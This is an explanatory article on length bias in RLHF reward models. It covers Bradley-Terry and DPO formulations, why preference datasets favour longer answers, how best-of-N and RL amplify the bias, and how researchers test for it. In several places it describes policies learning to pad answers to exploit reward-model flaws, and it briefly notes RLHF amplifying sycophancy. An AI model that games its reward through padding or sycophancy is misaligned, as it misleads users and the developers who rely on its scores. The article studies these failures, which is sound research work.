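# How preference data for reward models is built to reduce length bias and other spurious cues

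## What is a reward model, and how can response length mislead it?

A reward model assigns each response to a prompt a numerical score meant to predict which responses people prefer. Companies that build chat assistants use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a late stage of training that brings a language model's answers closer to what its users want. This training produces far more answers than people could read, so the reward model scores them instead. A well-known fault of reward models is that their scores tend to rise with length. The longer of two equally good answers tends to score higher, so a language model trained on those scores learns to pad its answers. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced the fault mainly to reward models learning from length imbalances in their training data. Much of the work on fixing it therefore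 changes the data by discarding some examples, recombining others or writing new ones.

### From preference pairs to scores

The training data consist of preference pairs, each with a prompt $x$ and two responses, one labelled "chosen" ($y_w$, for winner) and the other "rejected" ($y_l$). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, in which a language model writes two answers to the same prompt and a human labeller picks the better one. Labels can also come from other sources. Besides human judgements, Singhal and colleagues used a dataset in which StackExchange upvotes decided the winner, and another in which a model wrote the losing answers after being instructed, for example, to be unhelpful.

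A label records which response won and nothing about the margin. To get from labels to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces it through latent strengths: item $i$ has a strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge picks $i$ over $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score, gives

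$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. The Bradley-Terry loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed labels:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

If both responses get the same score, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss on that pair is 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If the rejected response scores 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13. Training lowers the average loss, and the pairs that the model currently orders wrongly affect its parameters most.

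The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Rafailov and colleagues note that adding any quantity that depends on the prompt alone leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which describes the Bradley-Terry formulation as dominant in current practice, gives the same warning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. A logistic regression will put weight on any variable that helps predict the label, even if that variable is not the reason for the label. The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response labelled better.

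A reward model is normally a language model with an extra linear layer on top that outputs a single number. Nothing in this design separates quality from length, so the model can learn to use any property of the text that lowers the training loss. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that scalar reward models lead the standard benchmarks, but calls their scores opaque and prone to surface bias.

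Another type of reward model reads both responses at once. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, gave a language model the prompt, response A and response B as one text, and used the probability that it outputs "A" to estimate the probability that the first response is better. Such a pairwise model is more flexible than separate scores. For instance, it can represent circular preferences, which no scalar score can. However, its output may depend on the order of the two responses, which *Think Before You Score* (2026) found to be a substantial problem in judging generated images, especially with smaller models. Liu and colleagues countered this by randomly swapping the responses and their labels during training. Pairwise models also need more evaluations to rank many responses. As *RewardAnything* (2025) points out, ranking 10 responses takes 45 comparisons, but only 10 separate scores.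 Reading both responses offers no obvious protection against length bias, since the model can compare their lengths directly.

### How a language model uses the scores

The policy is the language model that is meant to produce high-scoring responses. The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which samples N responses from the policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy's parameters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly is optimal for this purpose.

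Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the policy before this stage, the KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The objective has an exact solution, $\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

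Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, starts from this solution and removes the separate reward model. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the score of one response from that of another. What remains goes straight into the Bradley-Terry loss:

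$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

In DPO, the policy learns directly from the preference pairs, and the scaled log-ratio serves as its implicit reward. Misleading patterns in the pairs still affect the policy. The two approaches can also be combined by using a reward model to label new responses and then training a policy on those labels with DPO.

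### Length as a spurious cue

A spurious cue is a feature, such as length or formatting, that correlates with the preference label in the data but isn't what makes a response better. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) define a cue as spurious if changing it, while holding fixed everything that bears on quality, would leave people's preferences the same. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) define the term statistically. A feature is spurious if, given the prompt and the response's other features, knowing it doesn't change the expected true reward.

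Length is hard to classify under either definition, because a longer answer may be better for containing more, and Singhal and colleagues grant that length can be a legitimate thing to optimise. Length bias therefore means a reward model's tendency to score longer responses higher when their quality is no better, rather than any correlation between score and length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) makes the same distinction for school mathematics problems, where a correct solution can be terse or long-winded. It holds that verbosity alone should never make a wrong answer score higher than a right one, but explicitly does not require scores to ignore length everywhere.

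Other surface features can mislead a reward model in similar ways. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text, and *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* identifies an agreeable tone as another. Length has received the most attention, probably because it is easy to measure.

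### What a 60-to-40 lean turns into

Suppose that in a dataset of 100 pairs the longer response won 60 times. (Real datasets do lean towards longer winners, by varying amounts.) Take a model that ignores everything except which response is longer, and gives that one a lead of $w$ points. Its average loss is

$$-0.6\log\sigma(w)-0.4\log\sigma(-w),$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(w)=0.6$, that is, at $w=\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.41$. The model has 60% pairwise accuracy without having read a word. In terms of loss it has barely learned anything: 0.673, against 0.693 for a coin flip. Liu and colleagues give a starker version, in which 80% of winners are longer and counting tokens alone yields 80% accuracy.

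The weight of 0.41 accurately describes the data, in which the longer response has a 60% chance of being better. But best-of-N selection keeps the response with the highest score, however small its lead. If the scorer's only input is length, best-of-N therefore returns the longest response every time, and would do so even if the weight were 0.01.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general form of this. Let $g$ be any bounded attribute of a response, and let $U$ be the share of the policy's own responses that score no higher than that response. Best-of-N changes the average of $g$ by $N\,\mathrm{Cov}(g,U^{N-1})$. They apply the result to agreement with a user's false beliefs, but it also applies to length. With the length-only scorer, ignoring exact ties, the share of outputs from the longer half of the policy's responses rises from 50% to 75%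 at N = 2 and to 99.6% at N = 8.

Singhal and colleagues tested the rule on real models by sampling 8 answers per prompt and keeping the longest. Mean length rose from 59 to 117 tokens on conversational prompts and from 100 to 141 on open-ended questions. Simulated judges preferred the longer answers to ordinary ones 52% of the time on the conversational prompts and 48% on the open-ended questions, so the added length made essentially no difference. On technical questions, the longest answers won 57% of comparisons, so length is sometimes informative.

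In principle, reinforcement learning amplifies a mild preference less than best-of-N does, because the size of the reward difference still matters. Suppose the policy is initially equally likely to give a short or a long answer to a prompt, and the long one scores 0.41 points higher. At the exact optimum, the odds of the long answer are $1.5^{1/\beta}$ to one, where $\beta$ is the KL penalty coefficient. With $\beta=1$, the long answer has a probability of 60%, which matches the preference in the data. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds are about 58 to 1, or 98%. Singhal and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.04 in their standard runs. Actual training only approximates the optimum, but a small $\beta$ turns a mild preference into something close to the best-of-N rule.

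Any serious reward model scores more than length. If it also picks up real quality, a length bonus of 0.41 decides a comparison only when the other differences add up to less than 0.41. But with many candidates, the top few often have close scores, and even a small bonus can decide which one wins.

### Why more pairs of the same kind need not help

Collecting more data does not correct the error in the 60-to-40 example. The estimate of $w$ has a standard error of about 0.20 with 100 pairs and about 0.02 with 10,000 pairs, but in both cases it centres on the same wrong value, 0.41.

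One might answer that a model able to see quality as well as length would sort the two out, given enough pairs. Liu and colleagues show that it may be unable to. Let $S$ be how much better the first response serves the prompt than the second, and let $A$ be an artifact that depends on the two responses but not on the prompt, such as their difference in length. Suppose the labels depend on $S$ alone, with probability $\sigma(\beta_s S+\alpha)$. Now let the two be perfectly correlated, so that $A=bS+a$ with $b>0$. Then

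$$\beta_s S+\alpha=(\beta_s-b)\,S+A+(\alpha-a).$$

The function on the left side gives the artifact a weight of zero and the one on the right gives it a weight of one, yet both assign the same probability to every label in the dataset. Any loss computed from those labels is therefore equal for both functions, and adding more pairs with the same correlation would not change that. In the simplest case, $A=S$ and $\beta_s=1$, one function measures only quality and the other measures only length.

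The difference appears only on a pair that breaks the pattern, such as one where the first response is better by one unit but shorter by one unit. The quality function gives that response a 73% chance of winning, while the length function gives it 27%.

Perfect correlation is an extreme case, as Liu and colleagues say, and the 60-to-40 dataset is far from it. Lamparth and colleagues make the general point more loosely, saying that many reward functions explain the same preference data whatever the sample size, and that a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one. Moya and colleagues treat imperfect correlation most explicitly. They study DPO when the implicit reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and training changes the weights only a little, and they find two sources of weight on a spurious feature. Chosen responses may have more of the feature on average, or it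 may correlate with the features that matter, in which case some of the weight intended for those features goes to the spurious one. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) stress in *Selective Tie Learning* that both are properties of the distribution the pairs come from. Sampling more pairs from that distribution changes neither.

They prove that either source "generically" leaves a nonzero weight on length, but there is an exception. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula with quality as the only input, and the model can read quality off the text without error, the two contributions cancel. With enough pairs, the weight on length then shrinks to zero, as it does for an irrelevant variable in any correctly specified logistic regression, so more data can help in principle. Real reward models fall short of this ideal. Length is trivial to compute, but the network has to infer quality and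 often gets it wrong. As long as it does, length remains useful as additional evidence of quality. The cancellation also fails if the labellers themselves favour longer answers.

Moya and colleagues also trained small neural networks on artificial data with a strong spurious correlation, then tested them on pairs in which the correlation was reversed. Accuracy was about 25%, well below the 50% expected by chance, so the networks were following the spurious cue even when it conflicted with quality. Accuracy stayed at that level as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs, according to the companion post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*. Because the researchers built the correlation in, the result is little evidence of how bad ordinary preference data are. It does show that the kind of plateau the theorem predicts also occurs in models the theorem does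 not strictly cover. The researchers also point out that a weight on a spurious feature does no harm while the correlation holds. Optimising a policy against the reward model can easily break that correlation, since the policy can add words far more easily than it can add quality.

Additional pairs do bring other benefits. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons with labels from a much larger reward model, which they treated as the truth. The achievable gain in true reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that relationship held exactly, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by about a quarter. But if the large model has a length bias, the small ones learn it too, and by this experiment's measure that is a success.

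The data therefore need pairs that distinguish quality from length. When $A=S$, a pair whose shorter response is better would do this, as above. So would a pair of equally good responses of different lengths. The quality function predicts an even split for such a pair, while the length function gives the longer response a 73% chance of winning, so labels that favour each response equally often are evidence against the length function. Pairs of equal length and unequal quality also help, because the length function can only guess which response wins. The 40 pairs in the example that the shorter response won are already of the first kind, provided that the labels reflect quality and not carelessness. Liu and colleagues created additional pairs by matching prompts with responses written for other prompts.

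## Why are preferred responses longer in preference datasets?

In preference datasets with published counts, the longer response usually wins 55% to 63% of the time. Every step in building a dataset can add to this tendency: the choice of prompts, the models that write the responses, the human or automated judges that pick the winners, and the cleaning afterwards. Some of the tendency is probably justified, because longer answers often contain more information.

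### How large the imbalance is

The simplest measure of a dataset's lean towards longer responses is how often the longer response in a pair is the preferred one, where 50% would mean no lean. Singhal and colleagues computed this for three datasets, and Liu and colleagues for a 700,000-pair mixture of eight datasets. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) computed it for their evaluation split of OpenAssistant, a crowdsourced dataset, in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*. Lamparth and colleagues, whose appendix catalogues published evidence on reward-model biases, cite estimates by Findeis and colleagues (2025) for two collections of human judgements of chatbot answers.

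| Dataset | What decided the label | Longer response wins | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (long answers to open questions) | Human comparisons | 55.7% | Singhal and colleagues |
| Chatbot Arena | Human votes | 57.1% (estimate) | Findeis and colleagues, cited by Lamparth and colleagues |
| PRISM | Human judgements | 57.7% (estimate) | Findeis and colleagues, cited by Lamparth and colleagues |
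| StackExchange | Upvotes | 59.6% | Singhal and colleagues |
| OpenAssistant, evaluation split | Crowd workers and volunteers | 59.78% | Cai and colleagues |
| 700,000-pair mixture | Mixed, with many labels from GPT-4 | about 60% | Liu and colleagues |
| RLCD (conversations) | The instruction given to the writing model | 63.1% | Singhal and colleagues |

A reward model whose only input was which response is longer would learn to score the longer one 0.23 points higher if trained on the WebGPT pairs, and 0.54 points higher if trained on RLCD.

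Some of these figures are less certain than they look. Instead of counting words, Findeis and colleagues had a language model apply the principle of preferring longer responses and checked how often its choices matched the human labels. Cai and colleagues' published percentages for their split are all consistent with a total of 368 pairs. If that is the total, 59.78% is 220 pairs, with a margin of error of about five percentage points.

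A good part of the length imbalance may come from very short answers being rejected, perhaps because they leave out something the user needed. In the mixture of Liu and colleagues, the counts of chosen and rejected responses differ most in the two shortest length bins, a pattern that average lengths alone would not show.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer dataset of 40,476 samples, which human annotators labelled for the chip company Nvidia. The preferred responses are 3.6% longer in the multilingual part and 8.7% to 19.4% longer in the general, science and code parts. A few very long preferred responses could produce these differences, so they don't show how often the longer response won. They do suggest that preferred responses tend to be longer even when the labelling is fairly careful.

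### Prompts and the models that answer them

Many datasets take their prompts from real chatbot use. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang, Zeng and colleagues drew on ShareGPT, about 90,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared by April 2023, and on WildChat, a million conversations running to April 2024. The prompt affects how much a longer answer can add. Extra length is more likely to improve a travel plan than an answer naming a capital city. A dataset full of open-ended requests will therefore tend to have longer preferred responses, even if its annotators don't favor length itself.

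The multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference, which has the smallest length gap, may be a case of this. Its labels cluster around "equally good", and Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that its prompts may be easier, which would leave less difference between the answers. They also suggest that the judgements may be milder because a different company supplied the annotators for that part.

Next, models write the responses. For *HelpSteer* (2023), an earlier Nvidia dataset, a single model with 43 billion parameters wrote four responses to each prompt. HelpSteer3-Preference pairs responses from two different models, drawn from a pool of 17 with 2 billion to 340 billion parameters. Mixing models makes differences in quality clearer to annotators, but it also links quality to each model's writing habits. If the better models happen to write more, longer responses will win across thousands of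 pairs even if no annotator considers length.

Some datasets label the stronger model's answer as preferred without comparing the two answers. The label then depends only on which model wrote the text, so any habitual difference between the two models' writing predicts it. RLCD is similar. Its losing answers came from a model told, for example, to be unhelpful, and one easy way to be unhelpful is to write very little. This might explain why the strongest tendency toward longer preferred answers in the table is in a dataset where nobody compared the answers.

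The way responses are paired can widen the length gap further. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, has 64,000 prompts with four responses each, which GPT-4 scored. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a common way to turn these scores into pairs, which is to take the top-scoring response as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. If scores follow a bell curve and expected length rises linearly with score, this method makes the average length gap about 22% larger than picking two responses at random and choosing the higher-scoring one would. Under the same assumptions, pairing the best of five responses with the worst, as Liu and colleagues did when they built data for training their policies, makes the gap roughly twice as large as random pairing would. Both methods select pairs with larger score differences, which widens the length gap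 even though the scorer's preference for length stays the same.

### People, language models and rules as judges

In the written guidelines for HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues told human annotators to penalise unnecessary verbosity and, if two answers tied in every other respect, to prefer the shorter one. Taken alone, these rules should favour shorter answers.

However, the guidelines also rank the criteria: following instructions, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Completeness counts towards correctness, while verbosity is penalized under clarity, which ranks lower. An annotator who follows the guidelines will therefore prefer a wordy but complete answer to a concise one that leaves something out. In two of the three published worked examples that have a winner, the longer answer wins, and the explanation credits its additional information. In the third, the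 shorter answer wins because the longer one breaks a formatting instruction and gets facts wrong.

The annotators also wrote short justifications, which Wang, Bukharin and colleagues classified with a language model. By this classification, 63.7% discussed how informative the responses were and 19.7% how concise they were. A justification may mention concision to criticise it, so these figures don't show whether length made annotators more or less likely to prefer a response. They do fit the guidelines, which rank information well above brevity.

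For HelpSteer3-Preference, the company built on the same guidelines and recruited specialists, including people with relevant degrees for science questions and software engineers for code. It also asked the code annotators to check whether programs had enough explanatory comments, a reasonable criterion that makes good code longer.

Collecting several opinions per pair does less to reduce length bias than one might hope. Both datasets use three to five annotators for each pair and keep the three judgements that agree most. In HelpSteer2-Preference, discarding outliers and disputed pairs raised weighted Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, from 0.489 to 0.843. This filtering removes carelessness and individual quirks, but if most annotators prefer longer answers, they will agree with each other and the bias will stay in the data.

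Language models are much cheaper annotators than people. UltraFeedback supplied 340,025 of the roughly 796,000 source examples for Liu and colleagues' mixture, so GPT-4's ratings strongly influence it. GPT-4 rated responses for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness, none of which obviously rewards brevity. Its preferences also affect every label it produces, whereas the tastes of 6,400 human annotators will vary somewhat.

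It's harder to say whether human or model annotators favour length more. For humans, Lamparth and colleagues cite Saito and colleagues (2023), who found that preference rises with length in HH-RLHF, a large human-labelled dataset from Anthropic, and Stiennon and colleagues (2020), who found that controlling for length shrank the measured gains in human preference. For models, the catalogue lists several studies of verbosity bias and concludes that human and model judges can respond to length differently. The percentages in the table don't show which group favours length more, because each dataset contains different responses. A proper comparison would require both groups to judge the same pairs.

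People and model judges differ more clearly on another surface cue, the order of the responses. In HelpSteer2-Preference, people chose the second response 5.1 percentage points more often than the first. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues cite position biases of 25% to 75% for GPT-4 and Claude as judges. Those were 2023 models, and current ones may well do better.

Preference labels assigned by simple rules can also favor longer responses. StackExchange upvotes come from people who had no guidelines and were not asked to compare two particular answers. The longer answer has more upvotes in 59.6% of StackExchange pairs, which is close to the rates for paid annotators and GPT-4 in other datasets.

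### What cleaning removes, and what makers did about length

Dataset makers usually discard the pairs they trust least after labelling. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues gave annotators no option to call two valid responses equally good. They excluded pairs whose average judgement was still zero, which cut the dataset from 9,125 pairs to 7,118. Wang, Zeng and colleagues released such pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference but left them out when training their reward models. The mixture used by Liu and colleagues omits pairs with similar scores, where scores were available, because its compilers considered those labels more likely to be wrong.

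Discarding pairs with an average preference score of zero makes sense if the aim is to reduce noise, but it also removes pairs of equally good responses with different lengths, which help to counter length bias. Not every discarded pair was a true tie, since an average of zero can also mean that the annotators disagreed. Still, the discarded pairs make up 22% of the data, so the loss is probably not trivial.

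Dataset makers' documented efforts to reduce length bias are mostly in their annotation guidelines. Nvidia's annotators also rate verbosity separately from helpfulness, so a developer can decide how much verbosity should count. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tried weights from −1 to 1 on each of their five ratings, but they chose the weights by benchmark score and did not test their effect on length bias. A model trained on helpfulness alone scored slightly higher than the weighted model, 93.0 against 92.4.

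Another approach is to add a ready-made dataset designed to counter bias. Wang, Zeng and colleagues list OffsetBias, a collection of debiased data for training evaluators, among the sources of the Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference datasets of late 2024. Developers can also rebalance the existing pairs by length, but this has had mixed results.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the largest recent effort, introduces SynPref-40M, a collection of 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of them curated. People supervised the quality, and language-model judges working under human guidance extended the curation to millions of pairs. The paper reports that the resulting reward models resist style biases on benchmarks, but this doesn't show how often the longer response is preferred in the data. Lamparth and colleagues tested three of these models and found that score and length were only weakly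 correlated among responses to the same prompt, at 0.07 to 0.13 for general chat and close to zero for school mathematics. Some of the correlation in chat could reflect longer answers actually being better.

### Length as a stand-in for information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges mostly reward what longer answers contain. They assume that the quality a judge $e$ sees in a response $z$ to an instruction $x$ has two parts:

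$$Q_e(z\mid x)\ \propto\ D_e(z\mid x)+H_e(z\mid x).$$

The first part, $D$, is "desirability", the probability that the judge accepts the response. It covers properties such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and is assumed not to depend on length. The second, $H$, is "information mass", the amount of information in the response, measured as conditional entropy (roughly, how unpredictable the text is given the instruction). $H$ tends to grow with length, so on this account length affects the verdict mainly through $H$.

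To test this, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a standard chatbot test, under various special prompts. GPT-4 then judged these answers against its own ordinary ones, so a win rate of 50% means no difference. The first experiment kept information mass roughly constant and varied desirability. Repeating the same answer three times, which triples its length without adding information, gave a win rate below 50%. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details did much worse than ordinary ones, as did biased, illogical and toxic answers.

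The second experiment varied the amount of information by asking for concise or detailed answers. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. A prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic raised GPT-4's win rate against its ordinary answers from 50% to 70%.

The pasted answers are good evidence that a judge doesn't simply count words. The decomposition is less convincing because it adds a probability to an entropy, which have no common scale, so it can't show how much of a win is due to each. Asking for detail may change how careful or well organised an answer is, as well as how much it contains. And because entropy measures unpredictability rather than usefulness, a list of random facts has high entropy.

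The judge in these experiments was also GPT-4, so the results apply most directly to datasets labeled by models. In one example from Hu and colleagues, GPT-4 and people compared two answers about whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred the much longer answer and people preferred the shorter one, but they agreed when the answers had similar lengths. One example can't establish a pattern, but this is what one would expect if GPT-4 values extra information beyond the point where human readers do.

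If this account is broadly right, it explains how judges who dislike padding can still produce data that train a reward model to score it highly. Hu and colleagues found that information mass rises with word count in GPT-4's ordinary answers. Few real preference pairs contain an answer pasted three times, so the training data rarely separate length from information, and word count is much easier to learn. Lamparth and colleagues cite tentative evidence that reward models learn something subtler than word count. Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that scores rise little with length beyond about 100 tokens, which fits the idea that later words add less information. But a model that had only learned to penalise very short answers would produce the same pattern.

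## How can one tell whether a reward model relies on length?

Longer responses may score higher because the reward model relies on length or because it correctly rewards fuller answers. Comparing length with score across many responses can't separate the two explanations. Researchers therefore also alter the prompts, rewrite the responses, or collect pairs in which the longer response is worse. These tests measure different things, and the same reward model can seem to favour length on one and penalise it on another.

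### Correlation between score and length

Researchers compute a within-prompt correlation separately for each prompt's responses, then average the results. A pooled correlation treats the responses to all prompts as a single sample.

The within-prompt and pooled correlations between length and score can have opposite signs. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a factual question and two travel plans written for the same request. The answers have 10 and 20 words and score 2 and 1, while the plans have 300 and 400 words and score 6 and 5. The shorter response scores higher for each prompt, so the within-prompt correlation is −1. The pooled correlation is 0.91 because the travel plans are longer than the factual answers and happen to score higher.

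Best-of-N selection only compares responses to the same prompt, so the within-prompt correlation is the relevant one. The pooled correlation also depends on how scores differ between prompts, which Bradley-Terry training leaves undetermined. Subtracting 10 points from the scores of both travel plans would change no preference, but it would change the pooled correlation from 0.91 to −0.99.

The 2026 audit *One Bias After Another* tested a correction by Huang and colleagues that models the overall relationship between score and length and removes it. The test used five reward models and 64 responses to each of 512 chat prompts. The correction cut the average size of the pooled correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037, so by that measure the bias had almost gone. But the average size of the within-prompt correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. In three of the models, a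 weak preference for longer responses became a preference for shorter ones.

Best-of-N sampling can turn even a correlation of 0.10 between score and length into a noticeable shift in length. If scores and lengths follow a joint normal distribution, the highest-scoring of 64 responses is on average 0.23 standard deviations longer than a typical one, compared with 2.3 if the longest were always picked.

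*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that zero may not be the right target even for the within-prompt figure, because users sometimes ask for longer answers. An average near zero can also hide a preference for longer answers on some prompts and shorter ones on others.

### Taking away the prompt

If a reward model mainly judges how well a response answers its prompt, removing the prompt should leave it close to guessing. Cai and colleagues tested this on six reward models they trained on OpenAssistant data, starting from language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In one version they replaced every prompt with the words "empty prompt", and in another with a prompt from a different pair.

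Replacing the real prompts with empty or random ones had little effect. Average accuracy was 60.1% with the real prompts, 61.6% with the empty prompt and 60.6% with random prompts, and the models kept the same preference in 85% to 92% of pairs. The trained models were barely more accurate than always choosing the longer response, which would have scored 59.8% on this test set.

This is good evidence that the prompt had little influence on the scores, but weaker evidence about length. A careful human reader would probably beat chance without seeing the prompt, because some answers are visibly garbled, break off halfway or contradict themselves. Cai and colleagues also plotted scores against lengths and found a strong linear relationship in all three versions. The plots pool responses across prompts, but this matters less in the empty-prompt version, where every response has the same prompt.

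The result also depends on the test pairs. If both responses are on topic, the prompt may not help much in choosing between them. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, provide some evidence that this is common. They trained a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response, and used its error to measure how well the response fits the prompt. On 300 pairs about helpfulness, mathematics and safety, the best decoder could tell a chosen response from a stylistic rewrite of it 87.7% of the time, but from a rejected response only about half the time.

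By this measure, the preferred responses fitted their prompts no better than the rejected ones. If that is right, a reward model could learn many of the labels while mostly ignoring the prompt. However, the measure is probably crude, because a solution with an arithmetic mistake is as much about the problem as a correct one, yet some mistakes can't be spotted without reading the problem.

A biased model can also pass the prompt-removal test. For example, a model might add points for length only when a response is on topic. Its accuracy would drop to around 50% with random prompts, as expected of an unbiased model, but it would still favour longer responses with real prompts.

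### Making the better answer both longer and shorter

Another way to stop length from helping is to balance the test set. Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, once with the better response longer and once with it shorter, while keeping the meaning of both responses roughly the same. A model that judges only by word count scores exactly 50% on the balanced set.

On this rebalanced set, five of the six reward models scored below 60% and the sixth scored 60.75%. Average accuracy fell from 60.1% to 58.0%. Five models lost between 2 and 5 points, and one gained almost 3. Cai and colleagues call this reduction notable, but it is smaller than the prompt-removal test might suggest. Models that relied on length alone would have lost about 10 points. The original test set had only a few hundred pairs, so sampling error could account for much of the change in any one model.

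Reward models trained with the method that Cai and colleagues propose, which adds pairs containing explicit length instructions, score 70% to 73% on the rebalanced set, so the set is not simply too hard. The ordinary reward models therefore failed to capture something about quality, whether or not length was the reason.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of length bias, even on a balanced test set, where the longer response is better in half the pairs. A model that is right 90% of the time when the better response is longer and 30% of the time when it is shorter averages 60%, the same as a model that is right 60% of the time in both cases. The bias is the gap in accuracy between the two halves, which is 60 points for the first model and zero for the second. The average measures how accurate a model is when length doesn't help predict which response is better.

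The same researchers also tested the effect of length more directly by having each winning response rewritten at three lengths and comparing the scores. In the two model families they plotted, the ordinary reward model's scores rose with length. This comes close to the definition of length bias if the rewrites differ only in length. That is hard to guarantee, because a longer version may explain more, and any rewrite may take on the style of the model that wrote it.

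The models' preference for length did not help them judge whether responses followed instructions about length. When two responses both answered the question but only one kept to a stated word limit, the ordinary reward models chose that one about half the time.

### Benchmarks that set style against substance

Some benchmarks pair a superficially attractive response with a better one. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five open reward models on three such benchmarks.

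RM-Bench presents responses in several styles, from plain to elaborate. Its hard split uses the three style combinations in which the better response is plainer. JudgeBiasBench uses rewritten responses to test for particular biases. The scores below cover its seven subsets on superficial quality, which include length, assertiveness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

Liu, Miao and colleagues built the third benchmark, Arena-StyleConflict, from a public collection of 140,000 human preferences between chatbot answers. They kept English, single-turn conversations without code in which the voter had a clear preference. From these they selected pairs in which the rejected response was at least 1.3 times as long as the preferred one and had at least as much formatting. The final set has 1,000 pairs, all with their original wording.

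| Reward model | RM-Bench, hard split | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3, 1.7B) | 60.0% | 22.9% | 73.9% |
| GRM (Llama 3.2, 3B) | 48.9% | 36.2% | 70.1% |
| RM-Mistral (7B) | 44.6% | 20.3% | 63.2% |
| InternLM2-Reward (7B) | 58.3% | 50.7% | 57.8% |
| GRM (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 50.9% | 34.1% | 70.1% |
| Average | 52.5% | 32.8% | 67.0% |

The benchmarks clearly measure different traits. InternLM2-Reward scores best on Arena-StyleConflict and worst on JudgeBiasBench, while the Skywork model ranks first on JudgeBiasBench and second to last on Arena-StyleConflict. The JudgeBiasBench scores are also averages over seven biases, so one can infer little from them about length in particular.

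The overall RM-Bench score of 52.5% is close to what guessing would produce, but results differ greatly between subjects. In chat, the five models average 26%, so they choose the more elaborate but worse response about three times in four. In safety, they average 85%. The better response to a dangerous request is often a refusal, which may be easy to recognise even when it is plain.

The Arena-StyleConflict scores, which look the most alarming, are also the easiest to misread because of how the pairs were selected. Suppose that in every pair, 60% of people would prefer the longer response. The best possible predictor of a single vote then always picks the longer response. If one keeps only the votes for the shorter response, that predictor scores 0%. A score well below 50% is therefore partly what one would expect from a good model of noisy votes.

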